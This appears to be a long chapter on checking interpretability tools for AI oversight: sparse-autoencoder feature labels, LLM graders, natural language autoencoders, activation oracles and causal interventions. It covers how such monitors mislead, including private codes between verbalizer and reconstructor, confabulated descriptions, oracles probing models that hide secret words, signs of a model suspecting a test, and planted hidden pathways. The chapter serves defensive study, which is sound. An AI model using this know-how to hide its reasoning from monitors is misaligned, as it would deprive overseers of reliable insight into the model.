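Even when a feature comes from something the model learned, its label may name something related to what the feature responds to, rather than the thing itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined this for features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by running text with worked-out reasoning and ordinary text through a model, then picking the features whose activity differs most between the two. But written reasoning is also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds to "wait" would look just as much like a reasoning feature.

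Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that autoencoders will favour such cues. For example, the word "wait" might add a length of 3 to the activation along one direction in every passage of reasoning. The reasoning itself takes a different form each time, and its contribution, also with a typical length of 3, spreads over 100 other directions, with about 0.3 in each. If the decoder already has all the right directions, minimising the training loss moves every strength towards zero by λ/2 and removes any that were smaller than that. With λ = 1, the cue keeps 2.5 of its 3, while most of the small strengths disappear because they are below 0.5. If the small strengths follow a normal distribution, about 3% of the reasoning's squared length survives on average, compared with 69% of the cue's. This idealised calculation leaves out how autoencoders learn their directions, but it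 makes the suspicion reasonable.

To test it, they took the 100 features with the largest contrast in each of several models and layers, and found the tokens on which each feature was most active. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary web text. In the simplest version, three tokens went into a passage of 64. If the feature represents reasoning, this should make little difference. They measured the change as

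d = (average activation with the tokens − average activation without them) / standard deviation

For each feature, they tried eight ways of inserting tokens and kept the largest effect. They counted a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45% and 90% of the features showed at least a small effect (a d of 0.2 or more). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 500 passages in each group it would rarely produce a d that large even in the best of eight attempts. But a small effect means that the inserted tokens trigger the feature only weakly. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a passage with inserted tokens had a higher activation than one without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tokens had no effect. Between 23% and 66% of the features had a d of at least 0.8,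 which would raise the figure to 71% or more.

The results also depend on the model. In two models from the older Gemma 2 family, 43 to 56% of the features showed some effect, but only 1 to 8% showed a large one. Inserted tokens also do not always raise activation as much as real reasoning text does. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, they raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median, which a few very active features barely affect, rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

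Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages only with unaltered ones. An overseer who repeats the test should add a group of passages with the same number of unrelated words inserted, in case the feature responds to any interruption of the text.

### Searching for counterexamples

For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what pattern each feature responds to and write texts to refute the claim that it represents reasoning. One kind of text contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation rose above half of its maximum on reasoning text. The other kind paraphrased real reasoning without the pattern, and counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

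One feature was active on a passage that works out 63 times 400 by first multiplying 63 by 4. Gemini's proposed label for it was descriptions of handling things one by one. The feature was then strongly active on instructions for packing china by wrapping the plates "separately" and the cups "individually", and on similar texts about curling hair and ironing shirts. It was barely active on an explanation of how to count the time from half past ten to noon by adding the minutes up to eleven and the hour after that. Another feature responded to first-person plans of the form "First, I need to" on any topic, but not to the same reasoning in an impersonal style.

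None of the 248 features tested in this way in the main experiments passed, but nobody knows how often a good feature would pass, because no feature is known to represent reasoning. Ten rounds of deliberate search may turn up a few exceptions for almost any label. Some of the paraphrases also seem unfair. One for the feature above is just a remark that multiplying large numbers gets simpler with patterns like powers of ten. It mentions a method but contains no reasoning, so a real reasoning feature could correctly stay inactive. An overseer could calibrate the procedure by checking whether a feature with an undisputed label, such as one for the word "black", passes.

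Even with these reservations, the china and shirt examples show that the feature responds strongly to text in which nobody is solving a problem, so an overseer could not use it to tell whether the model is reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or a feature could respond partly to reasoning and partly to the wording that usually accompanies it.

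Part of the problem may be that the autoencoders in that study process one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. They note that "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses a change of plan without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but expresses no change of plan. After they removed cue words like "wait" from reasoning texts, a chunk-level autoencoder still detected 66% of backtracking cases, while the two token-level ones detected less than 5%.

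Wang and colleagues also drew 1,000 features at random from each autoencoder and counted those with a high-level meaning. A feature qualified if at least six of ten passages on which it was strongly active shared a concept and no simple rule about wording or punctuation explained them. In the chunk-level autoencoder, 34.8% of the features qualified, compared with 17.2% in a standard BatchTopK autoencoder. The dependence on surface cues therefore seems to come partly from the training method, and researchers can reduce it. But nearly two thirds of the chunk-level features still failed the test, and a feature computed from an average over a passage can't show an overseer which words were responsible.

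### Language models that grade language models

In all of these studies, language models did much of the judging. Korznikov and colleagues and Heap and colleagues each used a single language model to both write and grade labels. Ma and colleagues used one model to propose what a feature responds to, write the counterexamples and give the verdict. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop, because an error that the writer and the grader share may go undetected.

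Checking a label does not depend entirely on language models, because the grader's predictions have to match the feature's measured activity, which no language model can influence. A wrong label with clear implications should therefore lose points if the test includes passages that expose the error. Vague labels are riskier, because a grader with the same habits as the label's writer may guess what the writer meant and give credit to a description that would not help a person. Some judgements also cannot be checked against a measurement. In Ma and colleagues' search, a program can verify that the feature is active on the text about china, but only a reader can decide whether a paraphrase has kept the reasoning. An overseer with little time should use it to read the paraphrases.

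Using several models may help. For each feature, Kim and colleagues' system DECODE shows labels from three different language models and the results of three scoring methods, much as social scientists have several people code the same interview. Where they disagree, a person should look. Where they agree, the label is more likely to be right, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share a bias. The system then has the person assign each feature to one of five categories, which differ in what ought to happen next:

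| Category | What the person finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary point | Retrain the autoencoder |
| Noisy activation | The feature is active on passages with nothing in common | Filter the feature out |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | Generate a new label, with a prompt about spelling and wording |
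| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic, field or tone | Generate a new label, with a prompt about context |
| Well explained | The labels fit the passages | Keep the feature |

The order of the work matters. The person first compares pairs of similar features to catch arbitrary splits, like the one among words beginning with "sta", and only then checks whether the labels fit. If a label doesn't fit, the person asks whether the label or the feature is at fault. The "Stark" feature from the random network would be a case of missed syntax.

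Another way to avoid this loop would be to compare a language model's explanations with those of human experts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with attention heads, which are parts of a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Their system, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments on heads that researchers had already explained in six published analyses. A different model, GPT-5, judged whether the system's explanations matched the published ones. The system did fairly well, but so did a simpler version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

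Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial hints in the task. It might therefore match the experts without having learned anything from its experiments, so a match was weaker evidence than it first seemed. A mismatch could also occur because the experts were wrong. One published analysis describes a certain attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

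Both problems could also arise with feature labels, although the study did not involve sparse autoencoders. Public websites display labels for many features, and a language model may have been trained on them. People who write labels have also looked at a limited number of passages, so an overseer should test an expert's label the same way as a machine's.

### One label worked through the checks

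One of the features that Heap and colleagues show, from the first layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B, is labeled "Prefixes or words starting with 'Re' often indicating repetition, return, or renewal." Its fuzzing score is 0.961, which would put it near the top of most lists. An overseer could check the label as follows.

1. **Write down what the label predicts.** The feature should be active on words like "return" and "renew", and inactive on words that don't begin with "re". Both halves can fail.

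2. **Read the passages.** The five passages shown contain the names Kreep, Kreikas, Kreber, Kregen and Kreiger. What they share is "Kre", which doesn't begin with "re" and has nothing to do with renewal. The passage about Kreiger also contains "represented", so the overseer can check whether the feature is active there.

3. **See how widely the activity is spread.** The value of H for this feature is 0.009, which means that nearly all its activity falls on a single token. That alone refutes a label that covers hundreds of different words. It also makes the feature the kind that random networks produce in quantity, so it is no evidence of anything the model learned beyond the token itself.

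4. **Ask how the label got its score.** In fuzzing, the grader decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. "Kre" at least contains "re", while a randomly marked "the" or "house" does not, so a lenient grader could get nearly every case right. Detection might have been less forgiving, since many ordinary passages contain a word that begins with "re" and the grader would have wrongly accepted them.

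5. **Build passages on which the labels disagree.** The overseer now has a rival label, "the letters 'Kre' at the start of a name", and needs cases that separate the two:

| Passages that contain | Prediction of the "Re" label | Prediction of the "Kre" label |
|---|---|---|
| return, renew, repeat | Active | Inactive |
| Kreber, Kreiger | Inactive | Active |
| Brenner, Andrea | Inactive | Inactive |
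| Kremlin | Inactive | Inactive, unless the label should cover all words |

The first two rows show which label fits better. The others test how broadly the rival label applies. The result for "Kremlin" may depend on how the model splits the word into tokens, so the overseer should check the split before drawing a conclusion.

6. **Insert tokens into unrelated text.** Put "Kre" into ordinary passages, put "re" into a second set and an unrelated fragment into a third. If only the first set activates the feature, the surrounding text matters little and the rival label is probably enough.

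7. **Score the new label on fresh passages.** They should not include any that suggested the label, and the inactive ones should include near misses such as "Brenner". Report the share of active passages that the label covers and the share of matching passages on which the feature is active, since a balanced score can hide a very low value of the latter.

In DECODE's terms this looks like missed syntax, so the feature needs a new label but the autoencoder doesn't need to change. The mistake matters little for a surname feature, but a feature labelled "deception" could have the same fault and the same score. To detect this, the overseer would have to search for lies that don't activate the feature and honest text that does.

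A label that passes all of these checks still describes only when the feature is active. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model GPT-2 small has to complete with "Mary". Some autoencoder features were far more active when one particular name was the right answer. Munigety switched off fifteen of them at once, and the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the sentences.

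## Checking a written description of a model's activations

An overseer can test a feature label on any number of new passages, because the label should hold for all of them. But a written description of an activation applies only to that activation, so the overseer can't test it on other passages. The description may also contain many separate claims, some right and some wrong, and a reader can't tell from the prose which are which.

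### Oracles and autoencoders

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models on about a million questions with known answers. Some questions concern the instructions a model had received, some ask whether a text has a given property, and the rest ask for the words just before or after those that produced the activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. If u is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation under study, the program replaces u with

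u + ‖u‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Only the direction of v matters, since the formula rescales it to the length of u.

In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have little information. A false answer can also draw on the content of the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle's answer was a made-up, unrelated reason about how memorable a brand name was.

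A natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's method from the first section, takes no question. Its verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and its reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from z alone. The verbalizer's reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Both vectors have length 1, so this equals 2 cos θ − 2, where θ is the angle between them. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If one description leads to a cosine of 0.9 and another to 0.8, their rewards are −0.2 and −0.4, and training favours the first even if its claims are false.

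*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show what a reader will learn from a description. For example, suppose the verbalizer always swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse", and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reward stays the same, but every description that should mention a rabbit now mentions a mouse. Training starts from readable summaries and penalizes drifting away from them, which makes such a wholesale swap unlikely, but smaller swaps can still happen.

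The descriptions read like reports of thought, partly because of how training starts. To produce the starting summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to write what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text ends, and they acknowledge that this prompt is leading. Šekrst and Geld add that Anthropic's announcement described turning Claude's thoughts into text, and that press reports then presented the method as revealing what models really think, in terms that the technical paper avoids. They worry that readers will treat the text as testimony. Exact details such as names and quotations are the least reliable part of these descriptions, although in human testimony they often suggest a good memory.

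### Useful and mostly false

Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, using the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. In one test, they gave the judge only a description and ten possible continuations of the source text, each 32 tokens long, and asked it to pick the true one. In another, they gave it the description and the source text, and asked it to split the description into claims and mark each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

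| Model described | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text taken up by those claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

These results are compatible because picking the true continuation requires only enough information to reject the other nine. A description that gets the subject and type of text right may be enough, even if every name in it is wrong. Wrong details can also help if they resemble the right ones.

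One of the study's examples shows both effects. The source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description of Qwen's activation gives the real name three times, differently each time. An overseer could split the excerpt into these claims:

| Claim in the description | Result |
|---|---|
| The last clause gives someone's real name | Supported |
| The name is Kristopher Ellis | Contradicted |
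| The name is Scott Gellell | Contradicted |
| The name is Tracy Ellzell | Contradicted |
| A full stop or a continuation comes next | Not assessed, because it is a prediction |

Three of the four assessed claims are false, which is close to the false-claim rate for the two larger models in the study. But the description correctly indicates that the model has just read someone's real name. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" also end like "Grizzell", so the activation may have contained a trace of the spelling that the verbalizer turned into complete names. If those endings help the reconstructor, training rewards them. An overseer could reject at least two of the names without seeing the source, because the three accounts contradict one another.

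Lek and colleagues stress that they measured whether the source text supported each claim, not whether the claim was true of the model's computation. An unsupported claim can still be true of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a text about Korean historical records for which the autoencoder named a specific source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. A model that knows Korean history might well represent that title while reading the text. The judge also skipped claims about hidden computation, which are usually the ones an overseer cares about most, so the 76 to 93% figure does not apply to them. Their error rate is unknown, but there is little reason to trust the tool on claims people can't check when it is usually wrong on the ones they can.

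### Whether the reconstruction depends on a claim

A description can be false and still reconstruct much of the activation. An experiment that Denamganaï cites tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by training two autoencoders, one from Claude's usual summaries and the other from statements that Claude had been told to make false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the second explained 68%. A language model graded 99.3% of the second autoencoder's statements as implausible, meaning wrong about the text. It graded 92.4% of the first's as implausible, up from 79% before the reward training began.

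Both versions tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. A third autoencoder, whose starting summaries covered only the end of each text, still explained 67% of the variance. The experiment used a small, fairly old model and less training data than Anthropic used, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models. More encouragingly, when the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, training removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor and uses up limited space. The reward therefore discourages useless text, but not false text that helps reconstruction.

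Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing them. The method first puts reconstruction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

R = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here c₀ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that do not belong together. A language model then changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description alone. The claim's grounding is the fall in the score:

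grounding = R(original description) − R(description with the claim changed)

The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84. But when Dingeto changed 1,517 salient specific claims, only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. With a threshold of 0.02, the share was 4.2%, and with 0.10 it was 1.6%.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because, in a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be 7 or 8%, but nobody knows whether it does. The score seems to depend mainly on the general content, since it kept 89% of its value when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but only 4% when he masked the content words. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist, so the activations may not contain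 many of the details.

Anyone who repeats this test should check the edits. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote surrounding text, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories for which a program knows every fact. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. A description with a high score of 0.94 contained these words:

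| Word in the description | True word | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends most on the word "paint", but the activation comes from a point in the story before the painting, so it can't contain that fact. The verbalizer and the reconstructor have developed a private code in which "paint" stands for something else. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto exposed them by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded words that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded.

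Private codes do not seem to be the main problem in the released autoencoders. Denamganaï gave descriptions to a reconstructor from another model family and found no loss for Qwen, although Gemma's own reconstructor did better with Gemma's descriptions in some tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to settle whether a particular claim was true.

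### Themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read descriptions for their themes. With the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about finer details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. The researchers also compared descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true.

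The researchers' best example comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had learned from faulty training data, and the researchers then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A single mention of Russian would have been weak evidence, but the repetition, the near absence of other languages and the faulty data together make a strong case.

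However, ten matching descriptions of neighbouring activations are far from ten independent pieces of evidence, because the activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. A systematic error in the verbalizer could recur as easily as a correct claim.

A description that gets the theme right may also lack the detail needed for a decision. Denamganaï took 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, and had a generator write a true account of each and false versions that changed one or two claims. Monitors then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. A score of 0% matches the baseline with shuffled evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model reading the autoencoder's descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, and one reading an oracle's answers scored 19%. With the conversation itself, a language model scored 92 to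 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account belonged to.

Those accounts concern facts that anyone can find in the conversation, so an overseer should read that instead. Descriptions are more valuable when they add information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model may need the descriptions less.

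The results are worse when the question is what caused a model's answer. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and compared their answers. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Repairs and their effects

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If it points right or left, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor must still output a single direction. The squared distance between two directions is 0 if they match, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. Guessing "right" gives an average error of (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2 without the description and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 with it. No other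 guess does better in either case, so the description earns no reward even though it is true.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" is now useful. They compared the method with their own runs of the standard recipe:

| Model described | Unsupported or contradicted: standard | Unsupported or contradicted: Flow-NLA | True continuation picked: standard | True continuation picked: Flow-NLA |
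|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

The descriptions are about as useful as before and contain fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims are still unsupported. The new reward doesn't depend on whether the text supports the claims either, so it can still favour false but useful wording.

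After 500 steps of ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other measures. When they used such supervision throughout training, false claims also became rarer, but mainly because the text became vague. One description changed from wrongly naming particular universities to "Academic event or presentation announcement", with a "likely university setting", which is hard to fault but uninformative. A low rate of false claims is therefore a good sign only if the descriptions still make specific claims.

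They also found that longer training can make descriptions worse for auditing. All their scores improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model solved a maths problem or when a book was written.

Dingeto's repair, RECAP, trains the model under study together with small classifiers, adjusting the model's weights so that the classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations, such as whether certain words occurred recently. In the small model Pythia-160M, this raised the share of correct words in the descriptions from 6% to between 44% and 46%. A separate probe could then distinguish true claims about those words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. When Dingeto inserted false words chosen to do the least harm to the reconstruction score, the probe's AUROC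 was 0.952 with RECAP and 0.508, about the level of guessing, without it. However, the protection covers only the chosen facts, and most of it disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers.

Oracles need a measure of confidence because they answer in the same tone whether they are right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested several measures on models with one of 20 secret words. The tests used four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and measure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between an oracle's confidence and how often it is right.

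| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC for telling right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities over a list of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence does not show whether its answer is right. For a model that was hiding the word "blue", one oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Confidence measured by agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Restricting answers to a list of candidates works best, partly because it excludes empty answers such as "secret" or "password", which made up most of the errors in free-text answers.

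An overseer looking for a hidden goal that nobody suspects can't write such a list. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the most important case for auditing and recommend using agreement among samples for it. But every model they tested had a secret, so the results don't show how confident an oracle would be about a model without one.

### Rules for reading a description

1. **Read the source text first.** Write down what you want to know before you see the description. If the text answers the question, you don't need the description.

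2. **Split the description into claims.** Mark each as supported, contradicted, unsupported or impossible to check. Set aside names and quotations that are not in the source, and claims that contradict one another.

3. **Keep the theme and treat details as leads.** "The text gives someone's real name" may survive when every name is wrong. Don't let an accurate theme lend credibility to a surprising detail.

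4. **Look for repetition, and for rivals.** Generate several descriptions of the same activation and of activations at other tokens. Count how often the claim appears, and count comparable claims too, as the researchers did with Russian and other languages.

5. **Use a comparison case.** Run the tool where the claim should be absent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched descriptions for signs that Claude suspected a test, they also searched 50 ordinary coding sessions and found such signs in two, both of which were about designing tests.

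6. **Change the claim and rebuild the activation.** Check that the edit changed nothing else, and use a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer if one is available. A fall in the score shows that the reconstruction depends on the wording, but not that the wording is true.

7. **Ask an oracle neutral questions, many times.** "What language does the user speak?" gives less away than "Is the user Russian?" Use the agreement among about 20 answers as the confidence, and ignore any number that the oracle states. Ask the same questions about a model that should have nothing to report.

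8. **Treat what remains as a hypothesis.** In the Jonn Hart example, the claim that the model has just read someone's real name survives the check against the source. Whether the model uses that information to choose its next word is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the activation and watching what the model does.

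## Confirming an explanation by intervening in the model

Most of the checks so far compare an output with a text or with measured activations, which doesn't show whether the model uses what the output describes. The usual advice is to change the supposed cause inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. This is a more demanding test than any reading of activations, but it can still confirm a wrong explanation or reject a correct one.

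### Ablation, steering and patching

Suppose the explanation is that a direction v in a layer's activations carries some information. If v has length 1, v · h measures how far an activation h extends along v.

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (v · h)v | Whether the behaviour needs the information |
| Steering | h + αd | Whether adding the information produces the behaviour |
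| Patching along v | h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v | Whether giving input B the value from input A produces A's behaviour |

To ablate a direction v, a researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, removes the part of the activation along v, runs the remaining layers and compares the answer with the normal one. Steering instead adds a vector d, scaled by α, to the activation. Usually d is the average activation on one group of inputs minus the average on another.

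Patching copies an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one part. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that part's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the part seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. The researcher can replace the part's whole activation or only its component along the direction v.

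Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search, which adjusts v until patching along it changes the model's answers as the explanation predicts. The search can return any direction that has this effect, regardless of why it does.

### How a wrong direction can pass

Makelov and colleagues describe a way this kind of confirmation can fail, which needs only two dimensions. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when its score is positive and "Rome" when it is negative. One part of the model has an activation (a, b). The number a is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model uses it. The model adds 2b to its score, but b is 0 for both landmarks. The signal that determines the answer bypasses this part and adds 1 to the score for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum.

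The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) mixes a and b equally. The Eiffel Tower activation (1, 0) has a component of 0.71 along v, and the Colosseum activation (−1, 0) has a component of −0.71. Patching therefore adds 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the Colosseum activation.

| Patched into the Colosseum run | Activation (a, b) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
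| Only a | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| Only b | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| The direction v | (0, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 | Paris |
| The whole part | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |

The patch along v produces exactly the predicted answer, although this part of the model normally has no influence on that answer. The difference between the inputs comes from a, which has no effect. The patch carries this difference into b, a dormant pathway that the model never uses on these inputs.

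Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences about Mary and John. The model has to track which name came first, and an earlier analysis had found that one block of units in the eighth layer contributed little to this. But a search found a direction in that block that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds. When they removed the component of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

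The same search also found a valid direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its result. Patching along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar removal, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because information is less likely to bypass the patch there. They also recommend checking the result by other means.

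### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method, and they think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many units.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the removal test rejects sound directions. Makelov and colleagues' toy network puts a, b and the real signal c in one layer and outputs 2b + c. Both groups agree that c alone is a sound direction. But when Wu and colleagues removed its unreadable component, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained. That figure depends on leaving the remaining component at its shortened length. If its length is restored to 1, as the patching formula requires, both the sound direction and the misleading one keep their full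 effect. Either way, the removal test can't tell the two directions apart in this network.

They object to the GPT-2 result because patching along the direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large relative change in log-odds can also be trivial. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a model often share a job, so a part that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

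Makelov and colleagues were more successful at changing answers about facts, such as where a landmark is. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer. The direction would probably fail on other facts.

Both groups think that the block in GPT-2 normally contributes little to how the model tracks name order. They mainly dispute whether ordinary good practice would have prevented the mistake. A direction that works through a dormant pathway can still be useful for controlling the model, but an overseer who monitors that pathway to learn how the model normally decides will be looking at the wrong part of the model.

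### Planting a hidden pathway

Steering can also activate hidden pathways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small worked example with two classes of input. Adding a steering vector, the average difference between the classes, changes the decision for both inputs tested. For one input, the whole effect comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. For the other, it comes from a unit that the target class uses. Whether a steering vector gives misleading evidence can therefore depend on the input.

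Researchers normally can't tell which pathway a successful intervention used. To make this testable, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For the three more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions the search found on this task got most of their effect from the planted pathways. A high success rate therefore doesn't protect against a wrong explanation if the model has a hidden pathway that is easy to use.

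On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones did worse than guessing at catching such cases, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. A better test held later units within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for the visible kinds of pathway, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models for pathways in which every unit stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual.

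Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred the search from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of that model's successes on a task about singular and plural verbs looked suspicious. But the check missed nearly all planted pathways of the combination kind, so it is unknown how common those are in ordinary models.

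### When removing a true cause changes nothing

A correct explanation can fail an ablation test because the model has a substitute for the part removed. In the earlier example of two parts that each copy the input, switching one off has no effect. In language models, the substitute can also be harder to notice because it is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which later parts of a model took over when the researchers removed an earlier one.

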